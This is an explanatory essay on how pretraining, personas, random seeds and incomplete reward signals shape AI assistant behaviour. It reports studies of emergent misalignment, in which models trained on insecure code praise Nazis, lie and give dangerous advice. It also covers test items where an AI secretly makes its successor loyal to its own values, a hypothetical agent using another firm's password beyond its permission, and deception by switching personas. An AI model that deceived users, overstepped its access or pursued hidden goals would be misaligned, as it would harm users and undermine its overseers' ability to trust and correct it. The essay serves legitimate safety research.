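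Marks and colleagues propose that training a model to give output y to input x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. For example, researchers found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but someone writing in the 19th century might have used those names and given that number.

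The rule resembles Bayesian updating. Let p(c) be the probability that the Assistant is character c, and p(y | x, c) the probability that this character would answer x with y. After one example, the probability of the character becomes

p(c | x, y) = p(c) p(y | x, c) / Σ p(c′) p(y | x, c′),

where the sum runs over all the characters. Suppose a user asks for ordinary code, and the answer in the training data contains a security flaw without mentioning it. The table follows three possible characters, with invented starting figures and all numbers in rounded percentages.

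| Character | Before training | Chance of giving this answer | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Careless programmer | 8 | 30 | 53 | 33 |
| Saboteur | 2 | 60 | 27 | 67 |

If the user had asked for flawed code to show to a class, all three characters might comply equally often. The answer would then not be evidence about the Assistant's character, and the probabilities would stay at 90, 8 and 2.

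### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Experiments have found a similar contrast. In 2025, Betley and other researchers trained models on programming conversations in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

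*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from that research. One contained secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The second control had the same insecure answers as the original dataset, so the answers alone can't explain the difference in results. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

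Developers can use the same effect deliberately by changing training prompts to request behaviour they don't want a model to learn. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings, including one where the prompts requested code that works only on the test cases provided. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the skill the training was meant to teach. In another 2025 paper with the same main title, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data substantially reduced broad misalignment in three settings, although the models still showed the narrow habit, even when prompted without the instruction.

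However, changing the request may confine misconduct to certain prompts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested, then asked it ordinary questions worded like those requests. It gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never did so when the questions had standard wording. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent with the request-like wording.

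Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. After training on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to format its answers as Python code. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when a prompt contains certain cues.

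Some of those cues make little sense as evidence about character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions with details from Hitler's life, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, later led some of these models to say that they were Hitler. A person would read the two instructions as contradictory, but they share most of their words. The persona account therefore has to be combined with interpolation, because which character answers depends partly on how similar the prompt is to the training prompts.

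Marks and colleagues also cite another group's study of features in GPT-4o, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. One feature became more active in versions of the model with emergent misalignment. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature made misconduct more common, and weakening it made misconduct less common. This supports the persona view better than the behaviour alone does, because it links the misconduct to something the model had already learned from text about people.

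### When characters form

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for when such characters appear. They had 17 publicly available copies of OLMo-3-7B, each from a different stage of pretraining, continue passages about a character named Alex, who intends to cause harm in one version and doesn't in the other. For each copy, they averaged the model's internal activity over each set of continuations and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a persona vector, and adding it to the model's activity as it writes should make the text more malicious.

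This worked after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. Vectors from those early stages also changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them. Traits formed at different times. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early vectors were rough versions of the final ones, with a similarity of only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

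These results show that pretraining makes a character available early and keeps it available, but not which character the model adopts when nobody adds a vector.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

To test whether pretraining influences the Assistant itself, researchers have to change the pretraining text and compare the resulting assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, training each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They used ordinary web text for one model and the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out for another. For two more models, they used the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

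They then gave each model questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had written thousands of documents about situations similar to those in the questions drawn from articles, but none for the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

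| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect even on questions they didn't cover, so the model probably hadn't just memorised the right choices. However, the covered and uncovered questions came from the same generator and had the same form.

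All four models then went through the same post-training, in which they imitated good answers and learned from pairs of better and worse ones. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9 percent of article questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. Most of the safety examples in post-training concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have narrowed the gap further. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition and did not use RLVR.

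After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, which is harder to explain with the persona view. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that more descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant, but the assistant didn't become more malign when the documents were spread throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues found a lasting increase in malign behavior only with some other ways of adding the documents.

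Researchers also disagree about how early the change has to come. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents late. When they added them only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training, the assistant chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when they added them throughout. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10 percent of pretraining documents. Adding the reflections from the start rather than only at the end raised scores on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data by about 4 points for a small model and 19 for a larger one. Adding them at the end was enough for resistance to jailbreaks.

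One possible explanation is that Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like those in the test, and late training may be enough to teach a model how to act in those. Values that have to apply in unfamiliar situations may take longer to learn. The two studies also differ in model size, documents and tests, so comparing them can't settle the matter.

Minder and colleagues found that when the examples in post-training didn't match the character from pretraining, the model didn't connect that character with the Assistant, and much of the benefit disappeared. So pretraining doesn't settle how the Assistant behaves, even when developers deliberately put a character into it.

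A better starting character also doesn't necessarily survive narrow training on misconduct. The documents about aligned AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment in Tice and colleagues' models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a form of inoculation used during midtraining, the last part of pretraining. After further training on risky advice, one of its models gave misaligned answers on other subjects 17 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent without the inoculation.

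### Reinforcement learning on different starting points

The persona studies mostly train models to imitate text. They leave open whether pretraining has as much influence when a model learns from scores. The best evidence on that question comes from mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a known mix of datasets, each with worked solutions in a recognisable style. Some solutions were short programs, while others explained the steps in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with RLVR on school mathematics problems.

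The models quickly settled on one style and almost abandoned the others. In one experiment, a model initially wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the style of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28 percent in the style of TinyGSM. Reinforcement learning made TinyGSM's style dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, its style became dominant instead, and the final model was less accurate. Yet both models had started with similar proportions of each style, and in both, the TinyGSM-style solutions were more accurate at the start.

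Pretraining clearly mattered, since changing the data mix changed which style won. But nobody could have predicted the winning style from how often the pretrained model used each style or how often each was right. The KL formula would not have predicted it either, because it keeps correct answers in different styles in their original proportions. Model size also mattered. A 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM's short programs, while a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data came to prefer ordinary language, which it had used least at the start.

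Training on scored tasks can also teach a model when to use each method it knows. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small language model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the first number or backwards from the result. Each method suited a different kind of puzzle, but the model chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95 percent. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent. The researchers saw no new methods appear. By analogy, a coding agent could learn to be careful on the kinds of task where care raises its score, but the scores would not determine whether it is careful on another firm's server.

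Training can improve a model even when the rewards contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned rewards at random while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often did nothing for Llama3 and OLMo2 models. Such rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the improvement must have depended on what the Qwen model had already learned.

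Shao and colleagues think the training method reinforced something the model already did often. Before this training, the model wrote code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, and random rewards raised this to over 90 percent. They attribute the change to clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of a word. Suppose an update can multiply a probability by anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The upper limit for a word with a probability of 0.9 would be 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping restricts only decreases. For a word with a probability of 0.1, it restricts both increases and decreases. Random rewards push probabilities up and down about equally often, so words that were already likely tend to become more likely.

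Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains in the Qwen model but attributes them to data contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, the Qwen model could complete 54.6 percent of the test's problems and a Llama model only 3.8 percent. The gains also largely vanished on a newer test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) doubts that contamination is responsible and argues that clipping mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The review treats the question as open.

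The improvement would come from pretraining whether the cause is the habit or contamination, but the two affect the coverage gap differently. A strengthened habit could show up in new situations, whereas a memorised answer helps only with the question it answers.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the influence of earlier training more cleanly. It compares two versions of one OLMo-2 model, one from the end of the main pretraining run and one after 5 billion more tokens, an increase of about 0.1 percent. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so the extra text must have changed how the model responded to those answers and rewards.

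### Predicting behaviour in advance

Once a result is known, researchers can easily find a character that explains it. Models trained on insecure code praised Nazis, so researchers can say that the training drew out a malicious programmer. If the models had only become sloppy, researchers could have said that it drew out a careless one. In the table of three programmers, a single example makes both characters much more probable, and which one ends up more probable depends on starting probabilities that nobody has measured.

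The rule makes some predictions that researchers could test in advance. Suppose a company doesn't want its assistant to reveal its instructions. When a user asks for them, the assistant could say "I don't know", which is false, or "I can't say", which is true. Both answers keep the secret, so they would earn the same score for secrecy. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the false answer will make the assistant more willing to lie in general. An experiment could train one model on each answer and compare their honesty on unrelated subjects.

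Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt drew out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation. Measuring this beforehand therefore helps predict which prompts will work. The result would be expected under the persona view, because when a prompt already accounts for the behaviour, there is little to infer from it about the model's character.

But the linear predictor suggests the same result without assuming any characters. Training changes a model in proportion to its error, and if the prompt already produces the training answer, there is little error to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained with the instruction to be evil still learned the narrow habit. The persona view better explains why they learned that habit but showed much less of the broader misconduct.

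In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow training. They report that this activity could predict how aligned the models' answers to those questions would be afterwards. The result supports the claim that a model's earlier state influences what narrow training does to it, but it doesn't show that the influence works through characters, because internal activity contains information about many other things.

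For skills, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes checking a model before reinforcement learning by sampling many answers to each problem. If complete solutions sometimes appear, training can make them more common, but if the model can do each step and never puts the steps together, training may have nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments, some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve for this reason.

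A developer could treat conduct in the same way. Before training with any rewards, it could put the pretrained model in the situation with the other firm's server several hundred times, under descriptions of different programmers, and count how often each programmer uses the password. It could also measure how likely each programmer is to produce the answers that earn rewards on the scored tasks. Together these measurements would give a forecast that the developer could test against the finished agent. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) argues that the persona view needs forecasts like this to work. If the view is right, studying the pretrained model should reveal a lot about the finished one, or everything about it in the strongest version of the view.

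### How complete the account is

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so understanding the Assistant is enough. At the other, the model is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

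Between these extremes, a model might learn a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate Alice, a well-informed character, most of the time but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would deceive its users even though neither character was lying, so a developer who had checked that both characters were honest would miss the problem.

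Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this view, in which a finished assistant is still only predicting text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will solve a problem about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across variants of the test. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even within the user's message. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may have affected the rest of the model's writing, but they accept that other explanations fit too.

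They also expect that much longer post-training could create goals that don't belong to any persona. Reinforcement learning can produce a strong chess player from a network that was never trained on text, so it doesn't need personas to produce goal-directed behaviour. They had the impression that the persona view predicted behaviour no worse in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. That impression is weak evidence, and only experiments that follow a model through long reinforcement learning can show whether the prior weakens.

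### One prior or many

"The pretraining prior" sounds like a single tendency, but pretraining text contains saints, fraudsters and everyone in between. In terms of characters, the probability that a pretrained model gives answer y to input x is

p₀(y | x) = Σ p₀(c | x) p₀(y | x, c).

Each term is the probability that character c is speaking times the probability that c would say y. Suppose a careful programmer would use another firm's password 2 percent of the time and a reckless one 50 percent of the time. With the same pretraining, the model uses the password in about 4 percent of cases if the instructions make the careful programmer 95 percent probable, and in about 21 percent if they make the careful programmer only 60 percent probable.

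The format of the input also matters. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, the model treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. Tice and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of a prior, which describes how a pretrained model behaves when a prompt tells it to act as a particular persona.

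Pretraining text includes almost any conduct, so attributing an agent's behaviour to pretraining explains very little on its own. A useful explanation has to identify which character was likely to answer, and in what context, and show why post-training made that character more probable than others that could have earned the same score.

Sometimes neither pretraining nor the later training data can explain why models behave differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same answers about Hitler's life, changing only the seed. When the copies were later told to be funny in roleplay, some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90 percent of the time.

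## The view that nothing in the training settles it

The ten copies of GPT-4.1 differed only in their seeds, yet some claimed to be Hitler and others never did. One reading is that nothing the developers chose or measured determined which copies did. Somebody with complete records could still trace every change in each copy's weights, but the causes that made the difference, such as the order in which the examples arrived, were accidental from the developers' point of view.

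The chance term *s* in the linear predictor was an accident of this kind, because no scored task affected it. The view implies that a company could train the coding agent twice with different seeds and get two agents that pass equally many tests, only one of which asks before using another firm's password. The company can check this by retraining the agent with more seeds. If the agent behaves the same way under every seed, something the runs have in common determined that behavior.

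### Equal scores and different behaviour

Models with equal scores can behave differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues illustrate with a standard model of an epidemic. In this model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody can still catch the disease, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and the early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 if β is 0.2 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.6 and D is 2. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic the first has about 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second about 1.5 percent. A fitting program can return either version, depending on where it starts searching.

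D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

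Only the spread between the classifiers is evidence of underspecification. The fall in average accuracy affected all of them, and a shared fault can come from the training data. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with another random seed would probably not have helped, because the ink did predict cancer in the training photographs.

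The same team found underspecification in BERT, an early language model from Google. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. The team then measured how closely each model's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the real share of women in different professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so some of the random variation arose during pretraining.

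### One hundred readings of the same sentences

An earlier experiment shows what such accidents can affect. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer differed. On the ordinary test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

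The researchers then tested whether models could recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only compares the words in the two sentences will get such pairs wrong. Accuracy on them ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. In the training data, a sentence made of the same words usually did follow, so a model could score well on that data either by comparing words or by working out who did what to whom.

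*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later work showing that these two groups of models lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. Each model had therefore learned one of two distinct strategies by chance. The test had six main categories of sentence pairs, three in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer and three in which it gives the right one. The models were still reasonably consistent on five of the six, including two where a shortcut fails.

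### What changes with the seed

Part of any measured difference between seeds is noise from the limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained models.

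Noise also complicates the best-known result on safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small chat models on ordinary instructions and answers, with five seeds for each combination of model and data. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, versions of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

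The models chose their words partly at random during that test, so even five identical models would have received different scores. With 440 requests, this randomness alone could produce an average gap of up to about 0.05 between the highest and lowest of the five scores. The gap from 0.73 to 0.82 was also the widest in the study, so the seed's own effect was probably smaller than 0.09. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase. Evidence of this kind is scarce because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, researchers rarely pay to fine-tune a large model several times.

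Even fewer studies compare whole pretraining runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models and found that which harmful prompts a safety-trained model answers depends more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data. Repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware barely made the models more alike, so developers can't remove this randomness by fixing the seed.

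*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked such differences through pretraining. It compared five runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, by measuring how much their next-token predictions differed. The predictions quickly converged at first, because all the runs were learning which words are common. They then diverged as each run began to use context in its own way, even though all were getting better at prediction. Later the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but those of the smallest models never did.

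By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words than they had before any training. This fits the idea that chance matters most where the training text provides little evidence. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and runs of the larger models converged again faster, so today's models may agree on much more. Their training text would still contain few descriptions of an agent that finds a stranger's password in a configuration file.

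A search for alternative outcomes can also fail. In their study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. The narrow data may have determined the broad behaviour in that case, or a better-behaved model may exist that their schedule changes could not reach.

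### No rule of generalisation is best in every world

These experiments show what particular training procedures leave undetermined. A "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 covers every possible procedure. By this theorem, every rule for generalising does equally well on cases outside the training data when averaged over all possible worlds, weighted equally.

Suppose the coding agent will face three unscored situations, and in each it should either ask or go ahead. The scored tasks are compatible with all eight possible patterns of right answers. An agent that always asks gets all three right in one pattern, two right in three patterns, one right in three, and none right in one, for an average of 1.5. An agent that never asks also averages 1.5, as does one that decides by the length of the file name.

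Nobody thinks the eight patterns are equally likely, because if the agent should ask before changing one firm's server, it should almost certainly ask before changing another's. That judgement relies on knowledge about the world, and the theorem shows that a learner needs some such assumption from outside its data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call the missing information the underspecification gap. If every photograph of a bird in the training set was taken in the countryside, a classifier can succeed by recognising either birds or countryside. More photographs of the same kind won't show which it has learned, and neither will a better score on them.

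Wolpert's theorem is about whether a generalisation is right. It doesn't imply that the agent's behaviour is undetermined. Any particular agent will do something definite in all three situations, and its architecture, pretraining and training algorithm may produce the same behaviour under every seed. The theorem therefore supports the claim that scores alone can't settle behaviour, but not the stronger claim that nothing in the training does.

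### Counting the goals that fit

A related argument, called a counting argument, is about what a trained system wants. An agent might pass its tests because it wants to write good software, or because it wants something else, such as approval or more computing power, and has worked out that passing is a good way to get it. There seem to be many more goals of the second sort, so if training selects only for good scores, the agent will probably end up with a goal that nobody wanted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses arguments like this in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

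Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained networks do no better than chance on new examples. There are 1,024 ways to label ten new photographs as cats or dogs, all compatible with perfect performance on the training photographs, and only one is entirely correct. Counting would lead us to expect about five mistakes, but trained networks usually do far better. We can infer little from the number of possible outcomes unless we have a reason to treat them as equally likely.

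The count also depends on how we describe the possibilities, even if the agent stays the same. If its possible goals are to respect the other firm's property, seek speed, seek approval or seek power, one in four is good. If we split respect for property into respect for owners, fear of breaking things and a habit of asking, three of the six goals lead it to leave the server alone.

A justified measure would be the probability that the actual training procedure produces each outcome. Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes in the space of possible models, but that ratio has the same difficulty until someone specifies how to weight different regions of the space. In the linear predictor, if the starting values of *s* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, half the seeds put the agent above 0.5 on unfamiliar file formats, but fewer than one in a hundred do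 if the values cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The retraining experiments estimate this kind of probability directly. McCoy and colleagues could see how many of their 100 models used each reading strategy, so they didn't have to count the possible strategies. But an estimate from only a few runs is weak. If none of five runs shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If none of 100 does, the limit falls to 3 percent. Nobody can afford 100 pretraining runs of a leading model, and even then researchers would have to infer the models' goals from their behaviour.

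So Belrose and Pope have a good answer to anyone who gets a high probability of bad goals from counting alone, but their answer doesn't show that the probability is low. Showing that would require evidence about what training favours.

### A character left undefined

The essay "the void" (2025), by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist, argues that the missing information is about the Assistant itself. When a pretrained model continues a speech by a known politician or a letter from a tired nurse, there is a person behind the text, and the model can draw on what it has learned about people like that. The first chat assistants had no such person behind them. Researchers wrote sample conversations with a helpful AI that didn't yet exist, and trained models to continue them. The samples showed how this AI answered questions, but very little about what it cared about or what it was like when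 nobody was asking it for anything.

According to nostalgebraist, later training rewarded the character's answers without supplying what was missing, and models filled the gap with whatever they had, including science fiction about AI and writing by people who fear it. The essay is an interpretation and reports no controlled experiment. Developers can partly fill the gap it describes, as Anthropic tried to do with its documents about Claude's constitution.

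An undefined character isn't necessarily random. If all models are trained on the same stories about AI, they may all fill in what is undefined in the same way, regardless of random seed.

### When different models agree

Some evidence suggests that models do fill gaps in similar ways. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a page about success. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and used a standard program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models was 71 to 82 percent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

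These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request would normally be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs were also more than 80 percent similar. The original study's pairs were that similar two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains, but neither team compared the models with people.

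In one test that didn't rely on similarity scores, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. If chance alone had settled each model's choice, we would expect different models to have different favourites.

The causes of this agreement are unclear. Jiang and colleagues mention shared sources of data and training on text that other models wrote. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied tasks that call for a random choice. It found that the probabilities a pretrained model gave after certain opening words could predict the answers of finished assistants from another family. This points to something common in human text. But the researchers searched for the opening words that gave the best match, which makes some resemblance easier to find.

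Agreement between models shows that they share a cause. If 25 companies' agents all used the other firm's password, the random seed would be a poor explanation. The cause could be pretraining text, similar suites of bug-fixing tasks, or a habit that one company's model had passed to the others. Any of these could produce the behaviour without any company intending it, so the behaviour may not be due to chance even if nobody chose it.

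Disagreement is informative only between runs that differ by chance alone, such as two runs of one company's procedure. Agents from two companies differ in data, methods and size as well as seed, so any of these could explain a difference in how they treat the server. Even models that favour the same metaphor may differ in the rare decisions that matter most to a developer.

### Treating a missing score as uncertainty

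If scores leave behaviour open, a system could be designed to recognise this and act cautiously. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, a robot has to reach a target across a map. Its designer writes a reward that makes it take sensible routes on test maps with grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered and none of the test maps contained.

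A robot that takes the reward literally treats whatever number it implies for lava as the designer's wish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote for each type of terrain, and w the weights that express the designer's real wishes. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w).

The term P(w̃ | w) is high if a robot that followed w̃ on the test maps would do well under w. Those maps contain no lava, so changing the lava weight in w does not affect the term. The robot learns a lot about grass and dirt, but its beliefs about lava do not change.

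It then draws several plausible versions of w and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them. Suppose each step loses 1 point. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and the route around takes ten. Three plausible versions subtract an extra 0, 5 or 50 points for each step on lava. The direct route scores −4, −14 or −104, while the route around always scores −10, so the robot goes around. In simulations, robots that planned this way crossed lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally.

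The method can make the robot too cautious. If the new terrain had been harmless moss, the robot would have wasted six steps, and it would keep wasting them until somebody told it that moss was safe. Similarly, a coding agent that stopped to ask about every unfamiliar file format would be of little use. The method also works only if the robot notices that lava is new. If its sensors made lava look like reddish dirt, the robot would walk into it.

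Hadfield-Menell and colleagues programmed the caution into their robot, but a coding agent built on a language model has to learn it, and its training may have left open how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. The company could reward the agent for asking in a range of strange situations, retrain it with several seeds, and check whether every version also asks in new ones.

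## The view that pressure on the score degrades what is unscored

Suppose the company rewards its coding agent for asking in strange situations until it does so reliably, then goes back to training it on bug repairs alone, with no score for asking. The habit might survive, but on the fourth view further training will probably erode it. Asking takes up steps that the agent could use for the repair, so the two may compete. A habit can also fade because it tends to accompany failure. Model B lost much of its candour this way, even though nothing rewarded overclaiming.

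### Paying for one of two efforts

Holmström and Milgrom, the economists who studied jobs that an employer can only partly measure, showed in 1991 that paying for one kind of effort can raise or lower another, depending on how the two affect each other. A simple version of their model has a mechanic who spends t₁ hours on repairs, which the garage counts, and t₂ hours on careful diagnosis, which it doesn't. He chooses the hours that maximise

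wt₁ + a(t₁ + t₂) − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − ct₁t₂.

Here w is the extra pay for each hour of repairs, a is the satisfaction he gets from an hour of either kind of work, and the squared terms represent tiredness. Time spent on one task makes the other more tiring if c is positive and easier if c is negative.

His best choice for diagnosis is t₂ = a − ct₁, so the sign of c determines how diagnosis changes when he does more repairs. In the table, the garage raises w from 0 to 3. The value of a differs between rows so that he always starts with four hours each of repairs and diagnosis.

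| | Repairs before | Diagnosis before | Repairs after | Diagnosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts compete (c = 0.5, a = 6) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Efforts are separate (c = 0, a = 4) | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Efforts help each other (c = −0.5, a = 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

In the last row, the garage gets more diagnosis without paying for it. This could happen if finding the real fault makes the repair easier.

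Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer can put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives, and the others into a separate job with a fixed salary. Similarly, the company could have a second model, trained without any reward for passing tests, write the closing message.

A language model doesn't get tired, so competition between scored and unscored behavior must have another source. It might be a limit on the number of steps or the length of an answer. Sometimes the two behaviors are incompatible, as when an attempt that ends in "I don't know" can't also end in the right answer.

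### Optimising an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective for as long as it can. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them, but the machine's objective includes only some. Increasing any attribute uses up part of a shared budget, and each attribute has a minimum level.

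Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

This might still leave people better off than before, but the second theorem gives the condition under which it won't. If, for every level of well-being, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded, then people end up below any chosen level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Steadily diminishing returns are one way to meet it.

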